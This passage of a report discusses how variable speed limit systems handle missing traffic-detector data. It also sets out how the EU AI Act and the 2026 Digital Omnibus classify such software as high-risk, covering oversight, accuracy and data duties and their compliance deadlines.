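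A missing reading is itself weak evidence of an incident. Suppose the probability of an incident on a stretch is 3%. If readings are missing 36% of the time during incidents and 22% otherwise, a missing reading raises that probability to (0.03 × 0.36) / (0.03 × 0.36 + 0.97 × 0.22), or 4.8%, which is just enough to reach the lower of the two thresholds. The San Antonio figures are too old and too local to use directly, but an authority could calculate its own from archived data.

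If a gate blocks every reduction, the sign shows the highest variable limit, which the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Variable Speed Limits Guidelines* (2023) set equal to the limit that would apply without the system. Supporters of a gate can therefore argue that drivers lose nothing they would have had on an ordinary road. But drivers who are used to the signs may take a normal limit to mean that the road ahead is clear, and according to the same guidelines, many drivers left to their own judgement slow down too little and too late. A message that the queue warning is out of service would at least not mislead them, provided that it doesn't stay up for months.

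A lower default limit gives more protection but delays drivers. Reducing the limit from 110 to 100 km/h on 10 km of road delays each driver by 33 seconds, or about 270 hours a day in total for 30,000 vehicles. If queues are present only 1% of the time, the formula does not justify this delay even at the lower threshold. It might at a known bottleneck where a queue forms on one weekday evening in ten, but only during those evening hours and only while drivers still respect the sign. Colorado also sets different minimum limits for dry and adverse conditions, so weather sensors could support a lower limit in snow when the traffic detectors have failed.

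Wider margins delay drivers less than a permanent default limit. If a queue has entered a 3 km gap between working detectors, software can lower the limit on the whole gap instead of guessing where the tail is. Drivers then travel on average 1.5 km further at the lower limit than they need to, which adds about 18 seconds to their trip if the limit is 80 instead of 110 km/h.

*Data-driven Variable Speed Limit Design for Highways via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Li, Fooladivanda and Martínez, 2018) gives a mathematical version of such a margin. The method takes a few samples of past traffic, considers every probability distribution within a set distance of them, and searches for the speed limits that give the highest average flow under the worst of these distributions. With fewer samples, the distance has to be larger, which makes the method more cautious.

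The test simulated a 10 km road with an accident on one section and used only three samples. In five minutes of computing, the program found five usable sets of limits and rejected 13. The best one lowered the limit at the accident to 80 km/h. Finding the first usable set took two minutes, which is slow when a queue is growing. The simulated road could carry 31,000 vehicles an hour, many times the capacity of a normal motorway.

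Li and colleagues claim 95% confidence that traffic will flow without congestion, but the formal guarantee covers only the average flow. It also assumes that the samples represent the road, that drivers obey the limits and that the operator already knows how far an accident has reduced capacity. The method therefore allows for random variation in traffic, but not for a crash that no sensor has registered. It would have no samples on a road that has never had a detector.

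Adding sensors would address the objection, and the Dutch simulation suggests that a few reporting vehicles can supply much of the data needed. However, how often reports arrive depends on traffic. If 1% of vehicles report, a road with 3,000 vehicles an hour gets a report every two minutes on average, and one with 300 gets a report every 20 minutes. Fixed radar or cameras are harder to replace on quiet roads, where a stopped vehicle may be hit before any queue forms. An authority could decide where to install them by logging how many minutes each sign spends without usable data and comparing this with where collisions occur.

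## What the EU AI Act requires of road-traffic systems

European Union law partly determines how an automatic speed limit must cope with weak data. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, sets extensive requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Most of these apply to the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and others apply to the deployer, which uses it. A road authority that builds its own software is both provider and deployer.

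The Act covers only software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. If an EU authority used the Nashville system, the Act would cover the learned policy, but probably not the fixed rules that came before it. The Act would probably not cover a simple queue detector like HIOCC either, although an imputed speed of 70 km/h is just as dangerous in a system with fixed rules.

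### Safety components in road traffic

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make an AI system high-risk, and point 2 includes systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. Recital 55 describes these components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property, but that the infrastructure can function without. A queue warning fits this description well, because a motorway can operate without one but people can be hurt if the warning fails.

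The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified the definition. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or convenience, do not qualify unless their failure would endanger people. This exception matters because the provider states the intended purpose. A company could market speed-limit software as a way to improve traffic flow, but the software would still be high-risk if a malfunction endangered drivers.

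The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, two months before the Omnibus, and its test is narrower in two ways: a system must protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and it must do so directly. Read literally, this test would exclude most queue warnings, because a collision at the back of a queue injures people but hardly damages the road. The draft's examples are less strict, and one includes chain-reaction accidents in congestion.

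The draft also limits the high-risk category to systems used by entities that a member state has identified as critical under a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services. Two authorities could therefore run identical speed-limit software under different rules. The supplier might not know which rules apply, because the European Commission does not expect critical entities to disclose their status. The Commission suggests that suppliers can meet the high-risk requirements voluntarily, and that buyers can demand this in their contracts. An authority that has not been identified as critical could also demand it.

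### Three systems under the definition

The draft classes a system that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. Its examples don't include software that sets speed limits, but software that lowers limits ahead of a queue does much the same with signs. Such software would meet the first half of the Omnibus definition even if a missed warning left drivers no worse off than on a road without signs, because the purpose of the warning is to prevent collisions. An algorithm like SPECIALIST, which lowers limits to dissolve jams and save time, is harder to classify. Its classification would depend on whether a malfunction could endanger drivers, for example by abruptly lowering the limit.

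Under the draft, the classification should also take account of any backup that could prevent the harm. A separate queue detector with its own sensors might count. Nashville's speed-matching rule would be a weak example because it uses the same radar readings as the policy it corrects. Requiring operators to approve every speed limit would not change the classification, because the software would still have the same purpose.

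A forecast shown only to operators is probably not high-risk. The draft excludes a platform that analyses traffic flow but does not directly trigger changes in traffic management. It gives a reason in a similar example, about software that warns a power grid's control centre of possible outages. According to the draft, a wrong warning does not cause an outage.

This reasoning considers only false warnings, but missed incidents also matter. If a forecast shows free-flowing traffic around an overturned lorry, an operator may leave the camera pointing elsewhere. The draft is also inconsistent about software that only informs people. It classifies a real-time translation tool for control-centre staff and drivers as high-risk, along with software that detects power-grid anomalies to support decisions about shutdowns. A display that alerts operators to queues or stopped vehicles would therefore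 be closer to the high-risk category than a general forecast map.

A commercial speed feed, sold for route planning and many other purposes, is usually not intended as a safety component. If it only averages reports from vehicles, it may not be AI. But its supplier can still have duties if high-risk software uses the feed. Article 25 requires the software's provider and the suppliers of its components or services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added fines for breaching this duty.

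A speed feed is plausibly such a service. The agreement could define what a score of 20 means, and require the supplier to give notice before removing a field and to fill in the data-quality fields of DATEX II. The Act does not list these items, so the provider has to know to ask for them.

An authority can also become the provider of a high-risk system by connecting a low-risk forecast, meant only for operators, to its speed signs. Under the Omnibus, the original supplier must then tell the authority about known limitations and failure modes, unless the supplier has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. An authority that may want to automate its signs later should check whether the supplier has ruled out such uses before buying a forecast.

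### The exemption for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. It must meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of a completed human activity
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
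- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Providers judge for themselves whether a system qualifies for the exemption, but they must document their reasons and register the system. Systems that profile people cannot qualify, though software that works with average speeds would not normally profile anyone.

In its draft, the European Commission interprets the conditions for exemption from the high-risk category narrowly. Converting detector messages into a common format or removing duplicates could be a narrow procedural task. Filling in a missing speed is different because the software creates a value on which the speed limit may depend. Recommending a particular limit would not count as a preparatory task, because the draft excludes specific recommendations from that category. The draft also treats connected parts as a whole, so a supplier could not take an AI module that fills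 in missing speeds out of the high-risk system by selling it separately from the software that changes the signs.

Reliability flags get no special treatment. According to the draft, giving input data a score or ranking usually goes beyond a narrow procedural task. The draft also counts AI that supervises another safety system as a safety component, so an AI gate could be high-risk. A flag based on the distance to the nearest working detector, or a gate with a few fixed rules, would probably not count as AI, so authorities have a legal as well as a practical reason to try simple measures first.

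### Which duties a manual can meet

None of the five articles most relevant to data support expressly requires a reliability flag for each estimate. Some of their requirements can be met with documentation, while others apply while the system is running.

**Article 10** requires the data used to train, validate and test a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must also suit the place where the system will operate, and the provider must identify gaps that could prevent compliance. The Nashville policy was probably trained without any missing readings. A provider in the EU would need to justify that choice for a road where radars fail.

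Developers may make their data complete by imputing missing values, as Su and colleagues did before testing GenCast. The data set then looks better but no longer contains the outages that the system will face on the road. Article 10 does not apply to live readings and does not require a flag. Providers can show compliance through their development records.

**Article 13** requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. A manual can give this information, for example by warning that estimates more than three miles from a working detector are little better than historical averages.

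But operators can apply that warning only if they know which detectors are working. Article 13 also requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A speed of 70 km/h is hard to interpret without knowing whether it was measured, which is a good argument for a live flag. The wording also leaves room for a provider to argue that a separate list of broken detectors is enough.

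Article 14 is the best legal argument for showing operators a flag. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations, notice anomalies and correctly interpret its output while it is in use. They must also be able to override or stop it. The Nashville system might need a new control for this, unless SmartWay already lets operators raise a single limit.

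The same article requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. A training course could cover this, but Morar's first experiment suggests that general awareness may not be enough to catch faulty data, which is an argument for a flag. However, Article 14 requires only appropriate and proportionate measures, so an authority could argue that live camera images or fault alarms are enough without a flag on every estimate.

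**Article 15** requires appropriate accuracy and as much resilience as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, such as a broken detector. A warning in the manual is not enough, because the software itself has to handle the failure. The Act mentions redundancy and backup plans as possible solutions. A backup plan could be to switch to the next working detector, but the software must first identify that a reading is missing. In practice this calls for a flag inside the system, though not necessarily one that operators see.

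The accuracy figures are a weaker safeguard. Providers must declare them in the instructions, but the article does not expressly require separate figures for roads with and without working sensors. Providers of road-traffic systems also assess their own compliance, with no outside body involved, and could unintentionally overstate performance, as in Nashville's radar-only test.

**Article 26** sets out the deployer's duties. The authority must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national regulator. It must also keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

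A deployer must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls those data. Authorities own many of the detectors they use, so this duty could apply to a stretch of road where most detectors have failed. They have much less control over a purchased data feed. The duty requires continuous checks on the equipment, but not a flag on each speed value.

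The instructions can still make live information necessary. If they prohibit automatic speed limits when more than a tenth of the detectors are sending no data, the authority needs a live count of those detectors to comply. If they prohibit automatic limits wherever the speed is imputed, the authority needs a flag for each location where this happens. Precise instructions may therefore do more than the Act's general wording to get such flags added.

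### Dates, guidelines and standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date for systems listed in Annex III, including those for road traffic, to 2 December 2027. Older systems have different deadlines:

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New type or model, first sold or used from 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
| Introduced earlier, for use by public authorities, design unchanged | By 2 August 2030 |
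| Introduced earlier, only for private road operators, design unchanged | No deadline |
| Introduced earlier, design significantly changed after 2 December 2027 | From the change |

The deadline depends on when the first unit of a type and model came onto the market. An authority could install an older model on another motorway in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply, provided that the design had not changed significantly. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining a speed-limit policy on new data counts as a significant change. If it does, the duties could apply years earlier to regularly updated software.

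The Commission's classification guidelines are also unfinished. They were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that consultation on the draft ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. That version will have to take account of the new definition of a safety component. The Commission acknowledges in the draft that the guidelines will not be binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

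Harmonised standards are meant to translate the Act's general duties into technical requirements. A system that meets them is presumed to comply with the duties they cover. The European Parliament and Council cite delays in preparing these standards as a reason for postponing the duties. But Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, regardless of when the standards are published. Providers may therefore have to decide for themselves what counts as resilience to a failed detector. The Commission has also planned guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, which could address whether accuracy figures must distinguish between measured and unmeasured roads.

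Article 4, as amended by the Omnibus, already applies to AI that is not high-risk, including a forecast shown only to operators. It requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. A road authority could start by teaching operators that the map may show a speed for a road with no working sensor.
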